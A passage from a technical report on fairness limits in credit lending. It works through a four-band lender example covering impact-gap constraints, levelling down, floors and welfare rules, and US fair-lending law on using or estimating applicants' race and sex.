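| Change | Points of gap closed | Profit lost | Profit lost per point |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approve A's 75% band | 5.6 | 0.015 | 0.0027 |
| Refuse B's 85% band | 12.4 | 0.060 | 0.0048 |
| Refuse B's 95% band | 25.5 | 0.240 | 0.0094 |
| Approve B's 50% band | 3.8 | 0.120 | 0.0320 |

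The last column gives the values of m at which the decision under the rule changes. For example, for A's 75% band, −0.25 + (m/0.2) × 18.75 becomes positive when m rises above 0.0027. As the tolerance tightens, the lender makes the cheapest change first, then moves to the next cheapest once the first is used up.

So the lender begins by lending to A's 75% band. Among 1,000 applicants, this adds 60 loans, each with an expected loss of 0.25. A's mean gain rises to 26.6 and nothing changes for B, so the gap is now 11.25 points. No one else in A would benefit from a loan, because the only applicants still refused there are in the 50% band, whose scores would fall.

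From here the lender can narrow the gap only by limiting B's gains. The cheapest way is to refuse people in B's 85% band, who are profitable and would gain 41 points each on average. Of every 1,000 applicants, 240 are in this band. The lender refuses 121 of them to reduce the gap to 5 points, or 218 to close it completely.

| Limit | Approval rate, A and B | Mean gain, A | Mean gain, B | Profit | Accuracy |
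|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 40%, 70% | 21.0 | 37.9 | 0.340 | 70.5% |
| ε = 11.25 | 70%, 70% | 26.6 | 37.9 | 0.325 | 73.5% |
| ε = 5 | 70%, 55% | 26.6 | 31.6 | 0.295 | 65.0% |
| ε = 0 | 70%, 43% | 26.6 | 26.6 | 0.270 | 58.2% |

The policy at ε = 11.25 approves 70% of each group, so it is also the policy that demographic parity would produce. Equal opportunity would leave a gap of 11.9 points. In this example, both criteria therefore narrow the gap about as far as possible by helping A, and narrowing it further would reduce B's gains.

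Each point costs the lender more as the gap narrows. Closing the first 5.6 points costs 4% of its maximum profit, and closing the remaining 11.25 costs another 16%. *Balancing Competing Objectives with Noisy Data* (Rolf, Simchowitz and colleagues, 2020) proves a similar law of diminishing returns for decision-makers who give up profit to raise total welfare. In its data on about 40,000 YouTube videos, giving up the first 0.1% of viewer engagement raised estimated average quality by 1.1%. Further along the curve, a 0.3% rise in quality required giving up 5.2% of engagement.

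The order of the steps depends on the relative sizes of the groups. In a pool of 1,000 applicants, A has 200 members, so one more loan in its 75% band raises A's average by 18.75/200, or 0.094 points. One refusal in B's 85% band lowers B's average by 41.25/800, or 0.052 points. Each step costs the lender 0.25, so the lender starts with loans to A, which narrow the gap more for the same cost. If A made up 40% of applicants, the two figures would be 0.047 and 0.069, and the lender would start by refusing people in B instead. It could then reach a gap of 11.25 points without making any extra loans to A. The order switches when A's share passes 31%. I find this the most uncomfortable feature of the rule, because a lender with a large disadvantaged group can comply with a moderate limit and leave that group no better off.

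With continuous scores the two steps would overlap. Lending just below the break-even point costs the lender almost nothing, and so does refusing a loan just above it, so the lender would start by doing a little of both. The rule then amounts to a cut-off for each group, and the two move apart as m rises. Both start at an 80% chance of repayment. At m = 0.0027, the cut-off is 75% for A and 82% for B; at m = 0.0048, it is 73% for A and 85% for B. However high m goes, A's cut-off stays above 67%, the point at which a loan stops helping the borrower. Rolf and colleagues plotted the cut-offs for a limit on approval rates, using the 2003 credit scores and the same four-to-one loss ratio. As they tightened the tolerance, the cut-off for Black applicants fell below the break-even point and the one for white applicants rose above it, with small irregularities because the scores are discrete.

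All of this requires the lender to treat people with the same score differently because of their group. A later section reworks the example for a lender that cannot do so.

### Why accuracy rises while profit falls

Accuracy here means the share of applicants who are either approved and would repay, or refused and would default. It counts both kinds of mistake equally, so approving someone improves expected accuracy whenever their chance of repayment is above 50%. Approval improves expected profit only when that chance is above 80%.

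A's 75% band lies between these two points. Of the 60 people in it (per 1,000 applicants), 45 would repay and 15 would default. Refusing them all is correct in 15 cases and approving them all is correct in 45, so approving them raises accuracy by 30 in 1,000, or 3 percentage points. The lender still loses money, because the 15 defaults cost 60 and the 45 repayments bring in only 45.

Both measures fall in the second step. Of the 218 people in B's 85% band whom the lender refuses at ε = 0, about 185 would have repaid and 33 would have defaulted. Accuracy drops from 73.5% to 58.2%.

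Accuracy can therefore rise after a lender adopts a fairness limit even if the limit lowers profit, because the most profitable policy may not have been the most accurate one. The most accurate policy in this example approves the top three bands in both groups and is right 81.5% of the time. Its profit is 0.285, and it leaves a gap of 15 points.

### Whether a cut-off is still the best form

Every policy in the table of results approves people from the highest score down. Lenders like such cut-offs because they are easy to explain and run, but they may not be the most profitable policy under a limit on the impact gap. Liu and colleagues prove that cut-offs are optimal for any limit that equalises a weighted sum of approvals across groups, provided that the weight is positive at every score and that u divided by the weight rises with the score. Approval rates meet both conditions, since every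 approval has a weight of 1. For the impact gap, the weight is D(x), which is negative in the 50% band, and u/D is 0.040, −0.013, 0.006 and 0.012 from the lowest band to the highest. Both conditions fail, so the proof does not apply, and whether cut-offs are optimal has to be checked directly.

For group A, both u and D rise with the chance of repayment, so u + (m/g_A)D does too. The rule therefore approves everyone in the group whose chance of repayment is above some threshold.

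For B, the rule subtracts one quantity that rises with r from another. In the example, u − (m/0.8)D rises by 5 − 281m for each unit of r. At m = 0.0048 this is about 3.6, so B's policy is also a cut-off. Above m = 0.0178 the slope would be negative and the rule would favour B's least creditworthy applicants, but m never gets that high under a limit on gains. Once m passes 0.0094, the lender refuses everyone in B. B's mean gain is then zero and A's is at least zero, so B is no longer ahead and there is no reason to raise m further. The same argument works for any loss ratio and any pair of score changes that satisfy the stricter-lender assumption, as long as refusal counts as zero.

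A limit on levels is different, because B may start so far ahead that the gap stays too large even if the lender refuses all of B's applicants. Jabbari and Wang state a theorem that whenever some policy meets a limit on levels, there is a best policy with one cut-off per group. The theorem is wrong as stated. One step of the proof assumes that refusing a borrower with a negative expected change lowers the group's mean, but refusing the borrower raises it.

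The four-band example gives a counterexample to the theorem if the groups swap sizes, so that A is 80% of applicants. Suppose the bands have scores of 560, 640, 680 and 740, which puts B's mean 40 points above A's, and the tolerance is 10 points. Lending to everyone in A who would benefit closes 26.6 points of the gap. No cut-off in B can lower B's mean, so the smallest gap that cut-offs can achieve is 13.4. But the lender can reach 10 by approving 90% of B's 50% band and nobody else in B, which lowers B's mean by 3.4 points, and it still makes a profit overall. No sensible lender would want this policy, but it meets the limit, which no pair of cut-offs can do. Forbidding loans with a negative expected change repairs the theorem, because D is then positive for everyone whose approval the lender changes, u/D rises with the score, and Liu and colleagues' result applies.

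Jabbari and Wang's experiments suggest that using cut-offs loses little profit in practice. They compared the best pair of cut-offs with the solver's answer on synthetic scores and on the 2003 credit data. In these comparisons, they increased the number of points a borrower loses by defaulting until the stricter-lender assumption failed. The loss of profit peaked when the violation was mild and then shrank towards zero. When they let the lender approve a random fraction of people exactly at the cut-off, the loss stayed close to zero throughout.

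That random fraction matters when score bands are wide. At ε = 5 the four-band lender approves about half of B's 85% band, chosen at random. If it had to treat everyone in a band alike, it would do best to approve the top two bands in A and only the top band in B. The gains would be 21.0 and 25.5 points and the profit 0.280, so the lender and both groups would do worse than with random selection. At ε = 0 the only strict cut-offs that meet the limit are those that refuse everyone.

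A lottery is hard to defend to the applicants who lose it, though. Tang and colleagues designed their housing policy to give people with the same characteristics the same recommendation, because policymakers and applicants find differing recommendations unfair and hard to interpret. A lender can mostly avoid the problem by using a finer score, so that very few applicants fall exactly at the cut-off.

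### Charging for the gap instead of capping it

Instead of a hard limit, the lender can subtract a penalty from its profit and maximise

profit − λ × |B's mean gain − A's mean gain|

where λ is the penalty per point. This form is often easier to build into the training of a classifier, which usually works by maximising or minimising a single number. For any λ, the policy it produces is also the most profitable one within some limit, namely the gap that the policy ends up with. If a more profitable policy had the same gap or a smaller one, it would have scored better on the penalised objective too.

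In the example, the penalty has no effect while λ is below 0.0027. Between 0.0027 and 0.0048, the lender approves A's 75% band but goes no further, leaving a gap of 11.25. Above 0.0048, the lender closes the gap, and raising λ further changes nothing. Liu and colleagues prove the same pattern for penalties on differences in approval rates and in approval rates among repayers. Beyond some finite penalty, the policy is identical to the one under an exact constraint.

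Adjusting λ is an unreliable way to get a gap between 0 and 11.25 points. Just below λ = 4/825 (about 0.0048) the gap is 11.25, and just above it the gap is zero. At exactly that value, every gap from 0 to 11.25 gives the same penalised objective of 0.270, so the solver may return any of them, including the policy for ε = 5. A lender that wants a gap of 5 points can instead write the limit as a constraint or penalise the square of the gap. With a squared penalty, removing each further point reduces the penalty by less as the gap shrinks. A penalty of 0.00048 times the squared gap gives a gap of 5 points, but no coefficient, however large, closes the gap completely in this example.

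The penalty also shows how a limit values each group's gains. Rolf and colleagues show that a lender maximising profit under a cap on the difference in approval rates acts as if it placed a positive value on approving some members of the disadvantaged group and a negative value on approving some members of the other. A tighter cap gives these values more weight relative to profit. When the cap is on the impact gap, the multiplier rule gives the values directly. At ε = 0 in the four-band example, a point gained counts as 0.024 of a repaid loan's profit for an applicant in A and minus 0.006 for an applicant in B.

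Rolf and colleagues started with a lender that gives positive weight to everyone's welfare and approves anyone for whom a weighted sum of profit and benefit is above zero. With a weight of more than 0.0133 per point in both groups, the four-band lender would approve the top three bands in each. A's mean gain would be 26.6 points, the same as under any of the three limits in the table. B's would be 41.6, and the lender's profit would be 0.285, higher than under exact equality. The gap would shrink by less than 2 points. Whether this policy is better than the one with equal gains depends on whether the gap matters in itself or only as a sign that A is getting too little.

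## When the limit is met by making borrowers worse off

The impact gap is an absolute difference, so a lender can narrow it either by raising group A's mean gain or by lowering group B's. The four-band lender runs out of ways to help A once the gap is down to 11.25 points. It closes the rest by refusing people in B's 85% band, whose loans would on average have benefited both them and the lender.

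Philosophers call it levelling down when a change makes groups more equal by harming some people and benefiting nobody. The levelling-down objection holds that such a change cannot be an improvement, so equality cannot be all that matters. *The Unfairness of Fair Machine Learning* (Mittelstadt, Wachter and Russell, 2023) applies the objection to fairness research. The paper describes an imaginary cancer-screening model that misses more cancers in Black patients than in white ones. Its developers can make the model flag more Black patients, though this also causes more false alarms. If a gap remains, they can also make the model miss more cancers in white patients, which helps no Black patient. The paper calls the usual practice of measuring only the gap "strict egalitarianism by default", because it commits researchers to a philosophical position that few of them have chosen.

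They trace the problem to the equality constraint, which requires two numbers to match but does not fix the value at which they match. Developers therefore pick the value that loses the least accuracy. In both groups, changing borderline decisions reduces accuracy least. Group B's 85% band is borderline because a loan there earns the lender only a third as much as one in the 95% band.

Mittelstadt and colleagues checked how often this happens in practice by running the introductory code for Fairlearn, a popular fairness toolkit, on US census data about income. The toolkit raised the relevant rate for one sex and cut it for the other under all three equality criteria they tried. Standard fairness reports give only the difference between groups, so they don't show that one group's rate fell. A lender should therefore report each group's mean impact as well as the gap.

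### Lending to people who will probably default

A limit on levels can lead to outcomes worse than refused loans. Suppose the mean score starts at 600 in group A and 650 in group B, and the limit applies to their later scores. The table shows how the most profitable policy changes as the lender tightens the tolerance.

| Gap in later scores | Latest change to the policy | Later score, A | Later score, B | Profit |
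|---|---|---|---|---|
| 66.9 | None | 621.0 | 687.9 | 0.340 |
| 61.3 | Approve A's 75% band | 626.6 | 687.9 | 0.325 |
| 48.9 | Refuse B's 85% band | 626.6 | 675.5 | 0.265 |
| 23.4 | Refuse B's 95% band | 626.6 | 650.0 | 0.025 |
| 19.6 | Approve B's 50% band | 626.6 | 646.3 | −0.095 |

At a gap of 23.4 points, the lender refuses everyone in B. It can narrow the gap further only by lending to B's 50% band, where half the borrowers default and the average score falls by 37.5 points. The lender also loses money on these loans, and it makes a loss overall once the gap is below about 22.6 points. No policy can bring the gap below 19.6 points.

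A training procedure with a tolerance of 15 would therefore return No Solution Found, and collecting more records would not help. A lender can check for this in advance by using the linear programme from the previous section to minimise the gap instead of maximising profit. The tolerance is infeasible if the smallest attainable gap is above it. If the gap is below the tolerance and the procedure still finds no solution, the lender may have too little data.

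If the lender is stricter than the borrower's interest requires, a limit on gains avoids loans that lower the borrower's expected score. But developers often train classifiers to maximise accuracy, and this more lenient aim favours some of those loans.

In the four-band example, the most accurate policy approves the top three bands in both groups and leaves a 15-point gap in gains. Approving someone in the 50% band is as accurate as refusing them, so a classifier can approve everyone in B's 50% band and cut the gap to 11.25 points with no loss of accuracy. After that, refusing B's best applicants closes the gap with the least loss of accuracy. Each refusal in the 95% band loses 0.9 of a correct decision on average and removes 63.75 points of gain, more per correct decision lost than in any other band. The most accurate policy with equal gains approves everyone in B except 44% of its most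 creditworthy band. Its accuracy is 68.8%, compared with 58.2% for the best policy that gives B an ordinary cut-off.

Wilms and Heitz (2026) prove in *Fairness vs Performance* that this pattern is general. When a fairness measure depends on each group's average benefit, the best trade-offs between that measure and the decision-maker's own interest use one threshold per group, approving either everyone above it or everyone below it. Approving those below the threshold can be optimal only if the decision helps some people and harms others, as lending does. In their simulated example, the decision-maker breaks even at a 33% chance of success and the person affected at 50%. As the permitted gap shrinks, the best policy first approves everyone in one group and then starts refusing that group's most promising members.

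A lender can meet the limit this way without intending to. *Cherry on the Cake* (Favier and Calders, 2024) shows that a model which simply minimises a fairness metric while maximising performance often has to cherry-pick to some degree. Cherry-picking means choosing whom to select so that an unfair model superficially passes a fairness test, and the paper notes that researchers usually treat it as a sign of malice.

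### When the lender and both groups lose

*Causal Conceptions of Fairness and their Consequences* (2022) calls a policy Pareto dominated if some feasible alternative is at least as good for everyone and better for someone, and strongly Pareto dominated if some feasible alternative is better for everyone.

The parties are the lender, group A and group B, and each group's outcome is its mean gain. In the four-band example, the policy with a gap of 11.25 dominates every policy with a smaller gap, because B and the lender do better under it and A does no worse. It does not strongly dominate the most profitable of those policies, because A does just as well under them.

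Strong dominance appears once the lender must treat everyone in a score band alike. Tightening the tolerance from 11.25 to 5 then leaves the lender and both groups worse off, including the group the limit was supposed to help. A's mean gain falls from 26.6 points to 21.0, B's from 37.9 to 25.5, and the lender's profit from 0.325 to 0.280.

*Fair Classification and Social Welfare* (Hu and Chen, 2019) shows that tightening a parity constraint can lower the welfare of both groups, so someone who always prefers the "fairer" classifier will sometimes choose an outcome that is worse for both. *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness* (Corbett-Davies, Gaebler and colleagues, 2023) goes further, concluding that the common definitions of fairness, whether they restrict disparities or the influence of characteristics such as race, typically produce strongly dominated policies.

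In an earlier paper with the same title, Corbett-Davies and Goel (2018) recommended estimating each person's risk as accurately as possible and treating equally risky people alike. For the four-band lender, this means a single cut-off at its break-even point, which leaves a gap of 16.9 points and gives A's 75% band nothing. They accept that a bank might improve the long-run distribution of wealth by setting different standards for different groups. They object to using a fixed parity formula instead of working out who benefits, and the same objection applies to a cap on the impact gap if the lender looks at nothing else.

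### Whether the gap matters in itself

Most egalitarians are pluralists, as Mittelstadt and colleagues explain. They value welfare as well as equality, so they can hold that levelling down improves a situation in one respect while making it worse overall. The philosophers Thomas Christiano and Will Braynen argue that a proper principle of equality already prefers states in which everyone is better off. On either view, the levelling-down objection defeats only the extreme position that equality alone has value, but neither view gives a lender much reason to refuse B's 85% band.

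A stronger reply is that some goods are relative. If applicants from both groups compete for the same flats and landlords choose the tenant with the highest credit score, a higher score for someone in B can keep someone in A from getting a home. Suppose each point of B's mean gain harms each member of A as much as losing k points. Among 1,000 applicants, lowering B's mean gain by one point takes an average of one point from each of B's 800 members and is worth k points to each of A's 200. The total benefit rises only if k is above 4. Even in pure competition, k is unlikely to exceed 1, because a rival's gaining a point hardly hurts more than losing one. The argument then works only for someone who gives the interests of A's members more than four times the weight of B's. It would be easier to make if A were the larger group.

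Scarcity can also justify levelling down. Mittelstadt and colleagues accept some levelling down where a privileged group holds an unjustified share of something limited. Their example is American college sport, where few colleges could afford to extend the funding of the most prestigious men's teams to everyone. If the four-band lender cannot fund more than the 640 loans per 1,000 applicants it makes with no limit, each extra loan to A's 75% band displaces one to B's 85% band. Moving 60 loans raises A's mean gain by 5.6 points, lowers B's by 3.1 and leaves a gap of 8.2. Each moved loan takes an expected 41 points from someone in B and gives 19 to someone in A. People can reasonably disagree about that trade, but B's loss does make A's gain possible. Mittelstadt and colleagues doubt that the defence often applies to classifiers, which usually have no fixed quantity to share out, though a lender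 with a fixed annual budget does have one.

Levelling down can also express an attitude towards the people it affects. When a court ordered Jackson, Mississippi, to desegregate its public swimming pools, the city closed them all, and the US Supreme Court upheld the closure in 1971. Black and white residents were then treated alike, since neither could use a public pool, but Black residents could see that the city would rather have no pools than share them. Benton County, Oregon, also withdrew a benefit from everyone when it stopped issuing marriage licences during a dispute over same-sex marriage, but it meant this as temporary pressure to extend marriage to everybody. A lender that permanently refuses good applicants in B to improve a statistic is not trying to widen access to credit.

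### Floors, budgets and the worst-off group

The simplest safeguard is to set a floor for each group's average gain as well as a cap on the gap between groups. Weber and colleagues suggest using the groups' averages under the current policy as the floors. If the four-band lender currently has no limit on the gap, the floors are gains of 21.0 points for A and 37.9 for B. A's gain can rise to at most 26.6 and B's cannot fall below 37.9, so the smallest attainable gap is 11.25 points.

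The table compares this with four other rules. Where several policies satisfy a rule equally well, it shows the most profitable.

| Rule | Mean gain, A | Mean gain, B | Gap | Profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal gains, no floors | 26.6 | 26.6 | 0 | 0.270 |
| Smallest gap with both floors | 26.6 | 37.9 | 11.25 | 0.325 |
| Smallest gap with at least 90% of maximum profit | 26.6 | 34.0 | 7.3 | 0.306 |
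| Highest mean gain for the worse-off group | 26.6 | 37.9 | 11.25 | 0.325 |
| Highest mean gain for A, giving up at most 2% of profit | 23.6 | 37.9 | 14.3 | 0.333 |

A minimum profit protects the lender, and protects borrowers only incidentally. The lender in the third row makes every useful loan to A, then uses what is left of its 10% allowance to refuse people in B. A minimum accuracy is a worse safeguard, because lending to B's 50% band does not reduce accuracy.

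The fourth row follows the principle, associated with the philosopher John Rawls, of making the worst-off group as well off as possible:

maximise min(ΔI_A, ΔI_B)

Under this rule, the lender gains nothing by lowering B's mean. But B's mean also makes no difference under the rule as long as B stays ahead, so the lender needs a tie-breaker. If the lender breaks ties by profit, B's mean gain is 37.9 points. If it breaks them in favour of B, it also approves B's 75% band, which raises B's mean gain to 41.6 points and lowers profit to 0.285. The rule also does not limit how much the lender must give up for A. A later section describes a 2026 comparison of this aim with equality after deployment.

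Liu and colleagues propose a rule with such a limit, shown in the last row. Write b for the profit that the lender is prepared to give up:

maximise ΔI_A subject to maximum profit − profit ≤ b

The solution is provably a cut-off for group A. The lender approves A's applicants from the highest score down until it reaches the peak of the outcome curve or runs out of budget. In the four-band example, a budget of 2% of maximum profit pays for 27 extra loans per 1,000 applicants, a little under half of A's 75% band. A budget of 4.4% pays for the whole band. Any money beyond that stays unspent, since no further loan would help A. B's loans do not change. The drawback is that the rule does not take the gap into account, so the lender would have no reason to respond if B's gains doubled.

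*Fair Policy Targeting* (2020) uses the gap only as a secondary criterion. A planner first discards every policy that is Pareto dominated on the two groups' welfare, then picks the least unfair of the rest. If the four-band lender can fund every loan, the only policy left after the first step approves the top three bands in both groups and leaves a gap of 15 points. If the lender can fund only 640 loans, the groups compete for them and many policies remain. The least unfair is the one from the scarcity example, with a gap of 8.2 points.

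Mittelstadt and colleagues recommend minimum rates, such as a minimum approval rate for every group. On the census data, raising the minimum lifted women's rate of favourable predictions to men's without lowering men's, at some loss of accuracy. When they raised it further, both rates rose towards 100%. For loans, such an increase could harm borrowers. A minimum approval rate of 80% would force the four-band lender to approve applicants in A's 50% band, reducing the group's mean gain from 26.6 points to 22.9. If the lender approved everyone, A would gain only 15.4 points, less than with no limit at all. A lender should therefore set minimums for impact, not for approval rates.

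A floor at the current average does little to protect a group that the current policy already treats badly, and B's floor preserves whatever advantage the current policy gives B. If the limit is on levels, the floors in the example would be 621.0 and 687.9. With those floors, the smallest attainable gap is 61.3 points, wider than the 50 points the groups started with.

It is also very hard to verify that a policy meets a floor set exactly at the current average. The best policy with both floors leaves B's loans unchanged, so B's true mean equals its floor. Weber and colleagues' procedure returns a policy only when the data show with high confidence that the mean is above the floor. With an error limit of 0.1, it would reject this harmless policy about nine times in ten, however much data the lender had. Setting B's floor a point or two below the current average solves the problem if the lender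 has enough records to detect a difference that small.

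## Using group membership: the data, the law and the effect on borrowers

So far the four-band lender has known each applicant's group and used it in its decisions. It has even rejected some applicants in group B who were more likely to repay than some it accepted in group A.

A lender needs group membership to measure the impact gap and to train a classifier that stays within the limit. To measure the gap, it has to average past applicants' outcomes separately for each group. The lender could also use group membership to decide on applicants, but Weber and colleagues use it only for measuring and training. Although their records include each past applicant's group, the finished classifier uses only the other features, so two people with the same features have the same chance of approval. Their method would also work if group membership were one of the classifier's features, and the classifier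 could then treat the groups differently.

Liu and colleagues instead let the lender set a separate cut-off for each group. They call separate cut-offs "generally inevitable" for some fairness criteria and note that such cut-offs may face legal challenges. To avoid those challenges, a lender has to meet the limit with one rule for everyone, which can be much worse for borrowers.

### The four-band example with one rule for everyone

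Suppose the four-band lender must give everyone with the same score the same chance of approval, and the score is its only input. With no limit on the gap nothing changes, because its most profitable policy already approves the top two bands in both groups. To narrow the gap of 16.9 points, it now has three options:

| Change for everyone | Effect on A's mean gain | Effect on B's mean gain | Points of gap closed | Profit lost per point |
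|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approve the 75% band | +5.6 | +3.75 | 1.9 | 0.029 |
| Refuse the 85% band | −8.25 | −12.4 | 4.1 | 0.017 |
| Refuse the 95% band | −12.75 | −25.5 | 12.75 | 0.021 |

Lending to the 75% band was the cheapest step when the lender could do it for group A alone. Now the lender must also approve group B's 75% band, which makes up 160 of every 1,000 applicants. These borrowers' gains cancel two-thirds of the narrowing in the gap between the groups, and their loans also lose money, so each point of narrowing costs eleven times as much as before.

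Refusing good applicants now costs the lender less. B has a larger share of its members in the top two bands than A does, so refusing applicants in those bands hurts B more and shrinks the gap. To bring the gap to 11.25 points, the lender refuses everyone in the 85% band and a random 12% of those in the 95% band.

| Limit | Profit, separate rules | Gains of A and B, separate rules | Profit, one rule | Gains of A and B, one rule |
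|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.340 | 21.0, 37.9 | 0.340 | 21.0, 37.9 |
| ε = 11.25 | 0.325 | 26.6, 37.9 | 0.238 | 11.25, 22.5 |
| ε = 5 | 0.295 | 26.6, 31.6 | 0.106 | 5.0, 10.0 |
| ε = 0 | 0.270 | 26.6, 26.6 | 0 | 0, 0 |

At a tolerance of ε = 11.25, a lender that uses one rule for both groups loses 30% of its maximum profit, and group A loses almost half of its gain. With separate rules, the same tolerance costs the lender 4% of profit and raises A's gain by more than a quarter. Any tolerance tight enough to change the single rule leaves both groups worse off, and at ε = 0 the lender stops lending.

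Setting a floor at each group's current gain would prevent this harm but make the tolerance impossible to meet. With both floors in place, no policy based on the score alone can bring the gap below 13.1 points. The policy that reaches 13.1 points refuses a random 15% of the safest applicants while lending to everyone in the 75% band. Without a lottery, the only cut-off that meets both floors and narrows the gap is approving the top three bands, which leaves a gap of 15 points and a profit of 0.285.

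### How more features could help

Real classifiers use more than one score, which gives the lender more options. Extra information may, for example, predict repayment better. Suppose a record of rent payments divides the 75% band, in both groups, into equal halves with repayment chances of 90% and 60%. The 90% half is profitable, so the lender approves it even without a limit. A has more people in this band than B, so the gap falls to 14.25 points and profit rises to 0.395. Refusing 73% of the 85% band then reduces the gap to 11.25 points. Profit is then 0.344, slightly more than the lender made with no limit and no rent data, and A's mean gain is 22.9 points.

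A feature can also help narrow the gap because it is more common in one group. Suppose 80% of the people in A's 75% band have a short credit history, compared with 20% in B's, and that history length is unrelated to repayment. If the lender approves only the people in this band with short histories, it approves 48 in A and 32 in B. This narrows the gap by 3.75 points at a cost of 0.0053 per point, far closer to the cost with separate rules. Refusing 45% of the 85% band provides the rest of the reduction. Profit is 0.288, and A's mean gain is 21.75.

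In the second case, credit history roughly substitutes for group membership. A training procedure that searches for the most profitable classifier within the limit will find both kinds of feature, and nothing in it favours the kind that predicts repayment. The difference matters in law, as explained below. Better prediction can also widen the gap if the new data mostly identify good borrowers in B.

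### What lenders know about their applicants

In the United States, what a lender knows about its applicants' groups depends on the type of loan. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), a federal agency, writes most of the rules on credit discrimination. Its *§ 1002.5 Rules concerning requests for information* bars lenders from asking about race, colour, religion, national origin or sex, with a few exceptions. The ban does not cover age, so most lenders can measure a gap between age groups from their own files.

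Mortgages are the main exception. When someone applies to buy or refinance their main home, the CFPB's *§ 1002.13 Information for monitoring purposes* requires the lender to ask for ethnicity, race, sex, marital status and age. If the applicant declines to answer and the two meet in person or by video, the lender must note the applicant's ethnicity, race and sex as best it can from appearance or surname, so some mortgage records are guesses. For postal applications, and online ones without video, the lender may leave the answers blank.

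Blank answers about group membership can make a group's mean gain much less certain. In the examples here, a loan changes a score by between −150 and +75 points. If the lender cannot tell which outcomes belong to a tenth of group A, A's true mean gain could lie anywhere in a range 22.5 points wide, however many records the lender has. The lender can narrow the range only by assuming something about the people who did not answer.

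A CFPB rule with a compliance date of 1 January 2028 will also require small-business lenders to collect the race, ethnicity and sex of a firm's main owners. The CFPB's *12 CFR Part 1002* lists merchant cash advances, small loans and farm loans among the products that the agency excluded from the rule in 2026. The agency also dropped the requirement for lenders to report why they refused an application.

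Any lender may ask applicants about race or sex for a self-test, a voluntary check on its own compliance with the federal Equal Credit Opportunity Act. It must tell them that they need not answer and that it wants the information to monitor that compliance. The results are privileged, which limits their use against the lender, but under the CFPB's *§ 1002.15 Incentives for self-testing and self-correction* the privilege applies only if the lender takes corrective action. A lender that wants to measure borrowers' savings two years later may struggle to use this exception, because the Act does not mention borrowers' later finances.

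### Estimating group membership

Lenders that may not ask about race often estimate it from surname and address. The standard method is Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding, or BISG. It starts with the racial make-up of people who share the applicant's surname, taken from the census, and adjusts for where the applicant lives:

Pr(race | surname, place) ∝ Pr(race | surname) × Pr(place | race)

Suppose half the people with the applicant's surname are Black and half are white, and that a Black American is four times as likely as a white American to live in the applicant's neighbourhood. The estimated chance that the applicant is Black is then 80%.

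The lender can use these probabilities as weights, or it can assign a person to a group if their probability of belonging to it exceeds a threshold. A high threshold misses many people. *Fair Lending* (Baines and Courchane, 2014), a study for a trade association of lenders, tested the method on mortgage records that included applicants' race. An 80% threshold identified fewer than a quarter of the African American borrowers. A lower threshold finds more of them but mislabels more people from other groups.

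If the errors have nothing to do with how much people gain, they make the gap look smaller than it is. Let a be the share of people labelled A who really belong to A, and b the share of people labelled B who really belong to B. Each labelled group is a mixture of the two real ones, so

measured gap = (a + b − 1) × true gap

Suppose the four-band lender's estimates correctly label 60% of A and mislabel 5% of B as A. Among 1,000 applicants, 160 are labelled A and 120 of them belong to A, so a is 0.75. The other 840 include 760 people from B, so b is 0.905. The factor is therefore 0.655, and the true gap of 16.9 points appears as 11.0. With a tolerance of 11.25 points, the lender would conclude that its unconstrained policy already met the limit.

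A lender that knows the error rates can correct its estimate by dividing it by the factor. This enlarges the margin of error in the same proportion, so in the example the lender needs about 2.3 times as many records to reach the same precision. The lender must also measure the error rates on people whose group it knows, and rates measured on mortgage applicants may not apply to car loan applicants.

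The errors usually are related to how much people gain, since addresses are related to income as well as race. The method identifies members of A most reliably in neighbourhoods where most residents belong to A. Suppose the 120 people it finds gain 15 points on average and the 80 it misses gain 30, while the 40 people from B whom it mislabels gain 20. A's true mean gain is still 21.0 and the error rates are the same, but the measured gap is now 21.7 points instead of 11.0. In *Fairness Under Unawareness*, Chen, Kallus and colleagues (2019) found this upward bias in mortgage application data when they used location to assign people to racial groups. The size of the bias varied strongly with the threshold. Weighting by probability instead tended to understate the disparity.

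A lender therefore cannot assume that estimating applicants' groups will make its test of the limit either stricter or more lenient. Weber and colleagues' error limit does not cover wrong group labels, because δ accounts only for unlucky samples. More records would only make the lender more confident in a biased figure. Before relying on estimates, the lender should compare them with stated group membership in a sample of its own applicants that includes their later outcomes.

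### Group-specific cut-offs in US law

The Equal Credit Opportunity Act of 1974 originally covered only sex and marital status. In 1976 Congress added race, the other protected characteristics and income from public assistance. The CFPB's Regulation B contains the detailed rules. Lawyers distinguish disparate treatment, where a lender treats people differently because of a protected characteristic, from disparate impact, where a neutral policy harms one group more than others without a legitimate justification.

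Separate cut-offs by race or sex are disparate treatment. Under the official commentary in the CFPB's *Equal Credit Opportunity Act (Regulation B)* (2026), age is the only protected characteristic that a credit-scoring system may use, and it may not count against elderly applicants. A lender could therefore favour elderly applicants openly, but could not run the four-band policy with separate cut-offs for Black and white applicants or for men and women.

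Until 2026 a commercial lender could do part of this through a special purpose credit programme, which offers loans to a defined class of people who probably would not get them under the lender's usual standards, or would get them on worse terms. The class could be a racial group. The four-band lender's loans to A's 75% band resemble such a programme, since the lender normally refuses those applicants. But the programme would not have let the lender refuse ordinary loans to applicants in B's 85% band because of their group.

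The CFPB largely ended this option with a rule that the Federal Reserve's *Consumer Financial Protection Bureau’s Official Staff Commentary on Regulation B* lists as effective from 21 July 2026. Commercial lenders may no longer use race, colour, national origin or sex to decide who is eligible for these programmes. They may still use characteristics such as religion or age, but only with evidence that each participant would otherwise be refused credit because of that characteristic. The ban does not cover programmes that non-profit organisations run for their members or for economically disadvantaged people.

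### Constraints used only in training

Regulation B does not directly address a classifier that was trained with a limit on the gap between groups but ignores group membership when it assesses applicants. The best argument for allowing it is that the lender treats two applicants with identical features the same way, so neither can complain of different treatment because of race or sex.

The argument against it comes from a new passage in the commentary, which still prohibits neutral criteria that act as proxies for protected characteristics if the lender designed or applied them "with the intention of advantaging or disadvantaging individuals" because of those characteristics. The short credit history in the example above could fall under this ban, since it did not predict repayment and the lender would be using it only because it was common in A. The rent records are much easier to defend,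 because they identify people who are likely to repay.

The CFPB also objected to lenders "balancing" outcomes between groups to avoid liability, which it regards as treating similar people differently because of race or sex. A classifier that does not use group membership does not literally do this, but its training adjusts how it treats everyone to take account of group averages. A lender that adopts such a limit therefore takes a legal risk that it cannot measure from the regulation alone. It can reduce the risk by restricting the classifier to features with a documented link to repayment, but it then loses some of the flexibility that made the limit cheaper to meet.

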